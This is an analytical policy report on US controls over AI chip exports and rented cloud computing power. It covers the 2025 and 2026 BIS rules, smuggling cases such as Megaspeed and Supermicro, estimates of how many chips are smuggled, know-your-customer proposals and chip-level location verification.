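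In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three tiers, which Brookings' *Ball game's over* describes as allies without restrictions, countries of concern where exports were essentially banned, and everyone else. The first tier contained 18 allies. Most countries in the middle tier could import about 50,000 H100s in total over three years, unless they negotiated for more or their data centres received special approval. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced closed models.

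The middle tier had an exception for small orders, which let each buyer import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, unless the buyer was from an embargoed country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). So even the strictest worldwide scheme the United States has published would have let buyers in most minor states acquire a cluster of 1,000 chips without a licence.

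Companies and allied governments objected to the Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This caused confusion about which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used the gap to buy Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS said that such sales had needed a licence since 2023.

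The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public can still comment on it. It covers ordinary AI chips but uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", the term in earlier rules, because an executive order had changed the government's terminology.

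The rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent company, are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling its data centres in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The rule also restricts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

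It also contains a threat to minor states. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for its own purchases, or a lower standing in the American export system. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five.

### What the seller and the government check after delivery

Once a shipment of AI chips has arrived, the seller has few duties. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable when a distributor or reseller diverts chips, unless they had "knowledge" that this would happen. These companies must investigate warning signs, such as an order that makes no sense for the customer's business, and they may not avoid learning inconvenient facts. But a chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a small reseller before it reaches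 its user, and each company usually knows only the next one in the chain.

BIS can inspect a customer's site, but it often has no list of the chips that should be there. Its records show what sellers have shipped to the customer over the years, and most customers do not have to record which chips they still hold. Only data centres with a special approval must keep such a record and report twice a year.

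The agency is small for its task. Its budget was around $190 million for several years, until Congress added $44 million. The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for the 2027 fiscal year, which Gerut reports would double the export-control workforce. The requested budget would be less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the biggest smuggling case so far.

### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

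The November rule resulted from the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, not from the Supermicro case. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts how Megaspeed grew. In October 2023 the United States blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly created Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and within four days Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

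Megaspeed then signed up the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on Nvidia chips. Sellers needed no licence because, on paper, the buyer was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from Nvidia's customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. American export controls do not stop a Chinese company from buying AI chips inside the United States.

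By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though some could have been in storage. The US government confirmed in November 2026 that it was investigating (AFP, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*). The investigation began in 2024 and is now criminal (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). Malaysia is also investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent hardware abroad, and Singapore has charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). In December, the head of a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed was indicted in the US for allegedly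 conspiring to divert servers (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026).

Most other cases also involve a false buyer in Southeast Asia and paperwork to support the deception. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in the region. They allege that much of the equipment went on to China and that the conspirators prepared for inspections by filling a site with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro does not face charges.

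The owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, was arrested in October 2026. The allegation, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, is that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false statements about who would use them. The proposal notes that investigators in such cases reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

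| Case | Alleged cover | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2025 | fake property company, shipping through Thailand and Malaysia | 400 A100s delivered; later orders intercepted |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | about 1,600 chips |
| New York and Atlanta, 2026 | invented buyers in Thailand | 750 servers ordered, none delivered |
| Supermicro, 2026 | intermediary company in Southeast Asia, dummy servers | about 80,000 chips |
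| Earthmade, 2026 | false end-user paperwork | more than $300 million of servers |

In the third case, the controls worked. According to Gerut, the three defendants tried to buy $170 million of servers in 2023, but one supplier's compliance checks stopped the sale. A second attempt, to buy 500 servers, also failed. In March 2024, one of the defendants allegedly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, and his partner told him to delete every reference to it.

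### How many chips smugglers move

No one can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from the cases that come to light. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one handles. Epoch AI later used the same inputs, which were between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. The lowest values give under 8,000 and the highest give 1.8 million, and most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many chips each seller moves.

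Epoch AI combined this method with a second one, which starts from chips reported missing in indictments and news stories. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power). Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false, and raised it because it assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled up to the end of 2025. The combined estimate was 660,000 (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which would be roughly a third of China's AI compute.

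The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The assumed detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. But the lower end of the range is hard to dispute unless many of the allegations are false.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one of them, universities and research institutes acquire the chips directly.

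### What this means for weaker buyers

A minor state or a non-state group needs far fewer chips than China does. Epoch AI's median estimate of the flow to China in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 1,000 equals about eighteen hours of that flow. If North Korea had bought a cluster of that size, the purchase would not have shown up in any estimate of this kind.

The quantity would not stand out on the black market either. One Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Very large orders attract more attention. When one broker arranged a $120 million purchase of 2,400 chips, its size prompted Nvidia's staff to visit and check that the equipment was properly installed.

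That broker's price works out to $50,000 a chip, about twice what manufacturers charged. At that price, 1,000 smuggled chips would cost about $50 million. North Korea has stolen far more than that in cryptocurrency. Most terrorist groups could not afford that many, but sixteen chips would cost $800,000 and fit in two servers.

Weaker buyers lack some of China's advantages. Megaspeed could raise billions because it had Alibaba as a customer, and a front company for Sudan would have no such customer. China also has a large market in restricted chips, which are legal to sell there, according to Epoch AI. An Iranian agent with cash might be able to buy there, but would compete with Chinese companies and have to get the servers out of the country. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, which is a bigger problem for a buyer with few experienced engineers.

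Outside China, the best evidence of chip smuggling comes from Russia. Ukrainian investigators found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them from the United States, even though controls had tightened sharply after the 2022 invasion. Most were cheap, common chips such as microcontrollers, which are much easier to divert than AI servers because the world buys nearly a trillion chips a year. As for AI servers, Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, according to trade records. Each can hold eight AI chips, so if fully equipped the servers would have held almost 8,900, enough for eight or nine clusters of the size in the example.

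Iran and North Korea have experience with the same methods. Ukrainian plaintiffs are suing American chip companies over components in Russian missiles and Iranian-designed Shahed drones. A United Nations panel reported in 2017 that North Korean intelligence was behind Glocom, a company that sold military radios from Malaysia and bought parts through a network of agents abroad. North Korean intelligence could probably order servers in the same way.

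The small number of prosecutions involving weaker buyers is poor evidence that they have no AI chips. Gerut quotes defence lawyer David Rybicki as saying that cases linked to China are the government's top priority. He names Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives as stopping points for controlled goods. The November 2026 rule does not cover any of these countries by name, though exports to the Emirates already needed a licence.

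Non-state groups have a simpler option than smuggling, which is to have a sympathiser buy the chips. Someone with a registered company in a country outside the controlled country groups could lawfully buy two servers, as long as the seller had no reason to suspect who would use them. The licensing system does very little to stop a group such as a cult from doing this because it sorts buyers mainly by country, though that does help against states such as Iran.

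### Registries, resale notices and inspections

Several proposals would make chips easier to track after the first sale. Hendrycks and colleagues want every seller of high-end AI chips to apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported each resale or move. Tamper-evident cameras would confirm that chips stayed in their data centre, and inspectors would watch the disposal of broken or obsolete chips so that nobody could declare a working chip broken and sell it.

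Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners, from which BIS would pick chips at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The deadline is short so that a chip already smuggled to another country could not get back in time. They argue that the burden would be light, since data centres already remove failed chips. In one American computing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year.

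How well this works depends on how inspectors choose the chips. If a share s of the chips has gone missing, n random requests will include at least one of those chips with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n

If Megaspeed really had lost 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, ten requests would have had a 99 per cent chance of exposing the loss. But if 1,000 chips were missing from a country's total of 500,000, ten requests would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 1,500 requests to reach 95 per cent. Asking every owner for a few chips would work much better, because even a small shell company that had passed on its entire stock would fail at the first request.

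This requires a registry that includes small owners, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all foreign governments and resellers would cooperate. Owners could also send a fake chip with the right serial number, so embassy staff would need training to recognise one. Inspectors who visit in person can check that servers run, which the dummy servers in the Supermicro case would not have done. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use, and rate checks of export documents as weak because smugglers can forge the documents. They would let private auditors do much of the work, under an accreditation system that does not yet exist.

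A chip registry would miss any chips that left the legal market before it began, which Epoch AI estimates already number in the hundreds of thousands. Nuclear inspections had the same weakness in the 1980s, when inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Some legislators also want chips to report their own location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require.

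### The bills before Congress

The Megaspeed affair also helped advance legislation. In early December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose agreement Congress's leaders needed, let them attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this is a reliable way to turn a proposal into law. The bill's text, released on 8 December, included three chip measures, and the House of Representatives could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

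The proposed AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The president relaxed the controls on the H200 on his own, but he could not do the same for these chips while the ban was in force. The act would change little for minor states under an arms embargo, since BIS already reviews their license applications with a presumption of denial.

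McGuire writes that the MATCH Act would ban the export to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most sophisticated chipmaking tools that China can still buy. These are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Netherlands already withholds. The Act would affect minor states mainly indirectly, because if China can make fewer chips, it can sell fewer to countries that the United States refuses to supply.

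### Whether controls build up a rival supplier

Critics of the controls argue that they give China's chip companies a protected home market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The brokerage Bernstein forecast that domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market would grow from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of these to make millions of AI processors a month, but it still has to find enough high-bandwidth memory for them.

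Market share is weak evidence for this argument, because it rises whenever imports fall. If Chinese factories make 100 chips and importers bring in 900, the domestic share is 10 per cent. If imports then fall to 100, the share rises to 50 per cent, though the factories have made no more chips than before. Output is a better measure, and Huawei's is growing but remains a small fraction of Nvidia's. Chinese buyers are also willing to pay double for smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that they do not regard Huawei's as a full substitute.

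Supporters of the controls add that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. They point to July 2025, when the United States allowed H20 sales again and China's government restricted the imports itself, evidently preferring a larger domestic industry to a better supply of American chips. The controls have probably still helped Huawei, by leaving Chinese customers who might have bought from Nvidia with no other supplier, but lifting the controls would not have stopped China from trying to build its own industry.

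China's chip production may be far too small to supply its own AI companies but still ample for a friendly minor state that wants 1,000 chips. Whether Iran or Myanmar can get them then depends on whether Beijing approves the export, and BIS has little influence over that decision.

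## Controls on rented computing power

Many cloud services let customers open an account with just an email address and a credit card. The customer then picks a server, uploads a program and pays by the hour. At $2 per chip-hour, renting eight H100s for five hours costs $80. Renting hundreds of chips wired together usually requires a contract for months or years, because providers rarely leave a cluster of that size idle.

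Until November 2026, American export law hardly restricted the rental of computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided its rules did not apply to computing capacity supplied over a network. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

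### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows the name and email address a customer gave, how they pay and which internet addresses they connect from. Its billing records show how many chips the customer used, of what type and for how long. Its equipment measures electricity use and network traffic.

These records often reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute in step and exchange corrections every few seconds for weeks. Inference is less regular, because demand varies over the users' day and small amounts of text constantly flow in and out. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could use such signs to recognise large training runs without reading anyone's data. A customer could disguise the pattern, but only by wasting chip time.

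The provider usually can't see the content of a customer's work. Customers encrypt their files, contracts generally forbid the provider to look at them, and some customers rent bare machines on which the provider runs no software. A hospital's fine-tuning job and a criminal's can therefore produce identical bills.

Renting out computing power gives a government more control than selling chips does. Egan and Heim point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and can suspend access at any time. Nobody can do either with an ordinary chip after it has left the country. But suspension comes too late if the customer has already finished training a model and downloaded its weights.

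### The control of November 2026

Section 744.24, which the November rule added to the US export regulations, regulates renting indirectly, through the supply of chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data centre can be anywhere, so a site in Norway that serves a Russian company can fall under the rule. BIS will review applications case by case.

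The Bureau of Industry and Security also anticipated that data centres might change customers. If an operator buys chips to serve a Brazilian bank and then rents them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence at that point, even if somebody else imported the chips or the Chinese company gets access through a middleman.

"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Otherwise an operator could stay under the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings and connecting them.

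It is less clear whose use counts towards the total. Wiley's note describes computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". If BIS adds up all the customers from embargoed countries at one site, even a small Sudanese firm could push a data centre over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how sites are added up. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

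Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which for a cloud company means losing its supply of new chips.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its visitors, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is hard to enforce because a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model. A customer could say that its cluster ranks videos and then train something else on it, and the provider would have to detect this from traffic and electricity use.

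### What fits under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. They would fill 95 servers, draw a little under a megawatt and cost about $13 million a year to rent. Running all year at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A customer just below the threshold could not train a leading model from scratch in any useful time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years with today's methods. Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, would take about two years. But the customer could train a biological model the size of Evo 2 in twelve weeks, or fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens in under three minutes. It could also run about 15,000 AI agents at once, under the earlier assumptions for a cluster of 1,000 chips.

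The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at one time, but not the total over the years. A company could rent 750 H100s for a decade without crossing it, or rent 700 from each of five unconnected providers. Splitting a training run this way would be slow and awkward because the chips have to keep exchanging corrections, but hackers could easily divide their AI agents among five providers.

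Since TPP measures speed, faster chips do not raise the limit, which equals only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But better methods let a customer achieve more within it. If the computing power needed for a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, then two years from now a customer just under the limit will need about three and a half months to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Chips with more memory also let a customer do more. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 760 H200s can run more or larger models than 760 H100s.

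The threshold makes sense as a restraint on Chinese AI companies, which need tens of thousands of chips to compete with American ones, but it is far too high to stop a group that wants to adapt somebody else's model.

### Which customers the rule misses

Section 744.24 covers only customers headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, a shorter list than the one for chip sales. A seller needs a licence to ship AI chips to Pakistan or Saudi Arabia, but neither country is under such an embargo. A Pakistani company can therefore rent any number of chips abroad without triggering the rule.

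American sanctions on Iran and North Korea are much stricter than this rule. They forbid US companies to supply almost any service to those countries, however small, with exceptions such as personal messaging. But a company from either country is unlikely to give its real address. Glocom, the military radio business that North Korean intelligence ran from Malaysia, would have looked Malaysian to a cloud provider. The rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. That helps if the owners appear in a register, but not if a local nominee holds the shares.

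Non-state groups can avoid the headquarters test without any deception about ownership. A cult in Kenya could register a Kenyan company under its leaders' own names, and the new control would not apply to it at any number of chips. Several other American rules might:

- The State Department keeps a list of foreign terrorist organisations. Anyone who knowingly provides a listed group with a service commits a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.
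- The Treasury's sanctions lists include terrorists, criminal gangs and hackers. US companies may not deal with anyone listed, or with a company that listed people own at least half of. The Treasury can fine a provider that did not know who its customer was.
- Export rules forbid Americans to support work on chemical or biological weapons without a licence, wherever it takes place. The provider has to know about the work for this to help.

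The United Nations also lists members and associates of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and all member states must freeze the assets of those listed. This extends at least part of the protection to providers outside the United States.

| Customer | New control, above the threshold | Other American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in Iran or North Korea | licence needed | nearly all services forbidden at any size |
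| Company based in Myanmar | licence needed | mainly bans on listed people and companies |
| Company based in Pakistan | does not apply | mainly bans on listed people and companies |
| Kenyan company owned by a listed terrorist group | does not apply | all services forbidden |
| Kenyan company owned by an unlisted cult | does not apply | ban on supporting weapons work, if the provider knows of it |

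The last row is the most worrying, because a government can list only a group it has noticed and considers dangerous. The United States put Aum Shinrikyo on its terrorist list in October 1997, two and a half years after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway. Before the attack, Aum was a legally recognised religion with a chain of businesses, including one that sold computers, and it would have passed a check against any list.

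Screening can miss even customers whose names are already listed. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million over software and services that had reached customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia. The products reached them partly because Microsoft sold through resellers and did not always know the final customer. Its screening also missed some listed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

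### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check is meant to catch what a search of lists would miss. Banks have carried out such checks for decades to find money launderers, and Egan and Heim propose that the US government require them of companies that rent out AI chips. Suppose a two-month-old Kenyan company that describes itself as a crop-forecasting business asks for 500 H100s. The provider would go through these steps:

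1. Record the company's name, address, means of payment and contact details.
2. Verify them against official documents, and find out who owns and controls the company.
3. Compare all the names with the sanctions and terrorism lists.
4. Ask what the chips are for, and judge whether the answer fits. Crop forecasting rarely needs 500 H100s, and a new company with no customers should be able to explain where $9 million a year in rent will come from.
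5. Watch how the company uses the chips, repeat the check if its owners or its demand change, and report serious suspicions to the government.

A front company run by people with clean records would pass the first three steps, though it might well fail the fourth, as Megaspeed should have. But providers will not closely question everyone who rents eight chips for an afternoon.

Egan and Heim would therefore apply their scheme only above a threshold, set to catch the training of the most capable models and adjusted as the technology changes. They want the government to design it with the industry, tell providers clearly what to record and report, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. This would give officials early warning of a large training run by an unknown company, but would do little about a small run by a terrorist group.

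In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader scheme. American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the size of the purchase, and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The provisional reporting threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order and ten times what a customer just below the new export threshold could perform in a year. The identity checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so a group that could present itself as American would have avoided most of them.

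The department had not finalized the proposal by the time Biden left office. The reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks still had a legal basis because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS control remote access itself, whereas the new rule works only by controlling the movement of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and impose penalties. BIS could use this power where access to an item "could pose a serious risk" to American security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R.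 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee, and it had not become law by late June.

The act could close a gap that the November rule seems to leave inside the United States. BIS describes the rule as a control on overseas data centres, and a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported. The act would also allow BIS to write a rule based on a customer's purpose instead of where it is headquartered, and such a rule could cover a foreign terrorist group. But BIS would still have to write that rule, and providers would have to find out what each customer's purpose is.

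### What banks have learned

Dangerous customers are so rare that even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, five of whom are planning serious harm. A check that flags 80 per cent of dangerous customers and 2 per cent of the others would flag four of the five, along with about 2,000 innocent ones. Staff would have to investigate about 500 customers to find each dangerous one. If the company checked only its 500 largest customers, it would have about ten false alarms, but the five dangerous customers would probably not be among them.

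Banks have had a similar experience. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that 19 American banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year, filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts, and spent around $2.4 billion on the work. At the median bank, police or other investigators followed up about 4 per cent of the reports. These figures probably understate the system's usefulness, because the trade group wants lighter rules and a report that nobody follows up at once can still help an investigator years later.

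Checks also miss many of the people they are meant to catch. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as would-be customers, some with profiles suggesting terrorism or corruption, and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for the proper identification that international standards already required, and in 22 per cent they asked for none. A cloud provider that relies on company documents is exposed to the same weakness, since a buyer who hides their identity can present a genuine certificate of incorporation.

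Criminals have also learned to stay under reporting thresholds. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split their money into smaller deposits, a practice that Congress made a crime in 1986. A bank can notice several deposits at its own branches, but a cloud company cannot tell that its customer is renting 700 more chips from a competitor unless a government agency collects both companies' records.

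Records of customers' identities might be most valuable after an attack. If investigators trace an attack to a rented server, a verified name gives them a lead. The prospect of being found may also deter criminals, though perhaps not people who expect to die.

### Privacy, small providers and foreign clouds

Many customers have good reasons to object to their provider reporting on them. A drug company may be training a model on unpublished research, and a group of exiled journalists may not want its name in a register that a hostile government could steal. Supporters reply that the checks need to cover only identity, chip counts and hours, and that providers can keep the records themselves unless there is reason for suspicion. This addresses the drug company's concern better than the journalists', because the journalists want to protect their identity.

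American privacy law restricts what providers may tell the government. In June 2026, Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Moolenaar as saying that the bill would require companies to verify their users' identity. But reporting, as the sponsors describe it, would be voluntary, and a company that earns millions from a customer may prefer not to investigate that customer.

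The cost would be proportionally highest for small providers. The US Government Accountability Office studied eleven banks in 2020 and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at the three largest. Small cloud companies could share a verification service, or the government could exempt small rentals. An exemption would make sense for a rule aimed at leading developers, but a rule against misuse would then miss harmful fine-tuning jobs, which take thirty chip-hours.

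The United States has some leverage over foreign providers. Most of them run Nvidia chips and want more, so the threat of export restrictions gives them a reason to obey the November rule even if their own governments have no such law. The threat is weaker against a small company that owns a hundred old chips and does not plan to buy more, or against online marketplaces where individuals rent out their own graphics cards. A group that needs only sixteen chips can choose among all of these suppliers.

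Some attackers hijack other people's cloud accounts instead of renting computing power. In 2018 the security company RedLock found that intruders had broken into Tesla's cloud account and were using it to mine cryptocurrency at Tesla's expense. The provider had a verified customer with a good reason to use a lot of computing power, so checking the customer's identity and purpose would not have exposed the intruders.

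Chinese clouds that run Huawei's chips are the hardest for Washington to influence. Chinese law requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identity, so a militia in Myanmar might not be able to rent from them anonymously. But American investigators would see the identity records only if Beijing chose to share them.

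## Controls built into the chips

Licences and customer checks are much less effective once a buyer physically has the chips. Several research groups have therefore proposed building controls into the chips themselves. Some of these controls would only report information, such as a chip's approximate location, while others would stop the chip from working. Engineers can put them in the silicon or in the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device.

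### What current chips can already do

A modern AI chip holds a private key, a secret number unique to that chip. The chip can combine the key with any message to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip, but cannot use the public key to forge one. Attestation means using such signatures to prove which chip is replying and what firmware it runs.

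Many chips also have secure boot, which checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and keeps the chip from starting if someone has altered the firmware. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version with known flaws.

These features mostly protect a chip's user from outsiders, but a control against misuse has to work against the owner, who can take the chip apart. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its chips' security to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that someone with the right laboratory instruments might extract the keys. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's rollback protection is probably too weak for enforcing a treaty.

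Such attacks can be cheap. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's secure server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Nvidia's protections rely partly on a secure server processor, so the researchers could undermine them too.

### Working out where a chip is

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message. The check has four steps:

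1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. The server converts this time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip at most

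200 × t / 2 = 100t km

away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km.

The chip may be much closer than the maximum distance calculated from its reply time, because indirect cables, busy networks and the signing itself all add delay. Its owner can also delay the reply deliberately, which raises that maximum. But the owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light, and the chip cannot sign the number before it arrives, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A smuggler needs the chip to look near its licensed site, so adding delay doesn't help. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that slowed replies could leave the whole globe as a possible location, which would itself make regulators suspicious.

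Several servers can narrow the area to one country. Suppose a chip is licensed for a data centre in Bangkok. A server in the same city gets a reply in 1.8 milliseconds, so the chip is within 180 km of it. That circle includes a strip of Myanmar, an embargoed country. A second server, in Nakhon Ratchasima to the north-east, gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, so the chip is within 300 km of that server. The second circle includes part of Cambodia but not Myanmar. The chip must be where the circles overlap, and all the land there is Thai. If someone moved the chip to Yangon, about 580 km from Bangkok, its replies to the Bangkok server would take at least 5.8 milliseconds over fibre.

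Radio signals can exceed the figure of 200 km per millisecond. They travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean "within 1,500 km". A regulator who wanted a smaller circle might instead use the typical delay on the public internet and assume, for example, that a 10-millisecond round trip means 600 km. But a chip on a direct private line could reply that quickly from 1,000 km away. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider such artificially fast replies a greater concern than slow ones. Using the physical limit avoids this problem, but it makes the circles larger, so regulators need more servers near sensitive borders.

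The check also fails if an owner copies the chip's key to a decoy at the licensed site, or if an attacker takes over the servers. It also cannot locate a chip that is in a crate or disconnected from the internet, as some secure data centres are. Regulators would have to treat a long period without a response as a reason to investigate.

Tee and Happel tried to solve the problem of copied keys by identifying chips from tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to a shared counter, and the order in which they arrive differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

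But each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner found a way to finish it 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would let the chip sit up to 2,900 km farther away and still reply as quickly. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method still needs red-teaming, in which experts try to break it, and tests of whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or heat up.

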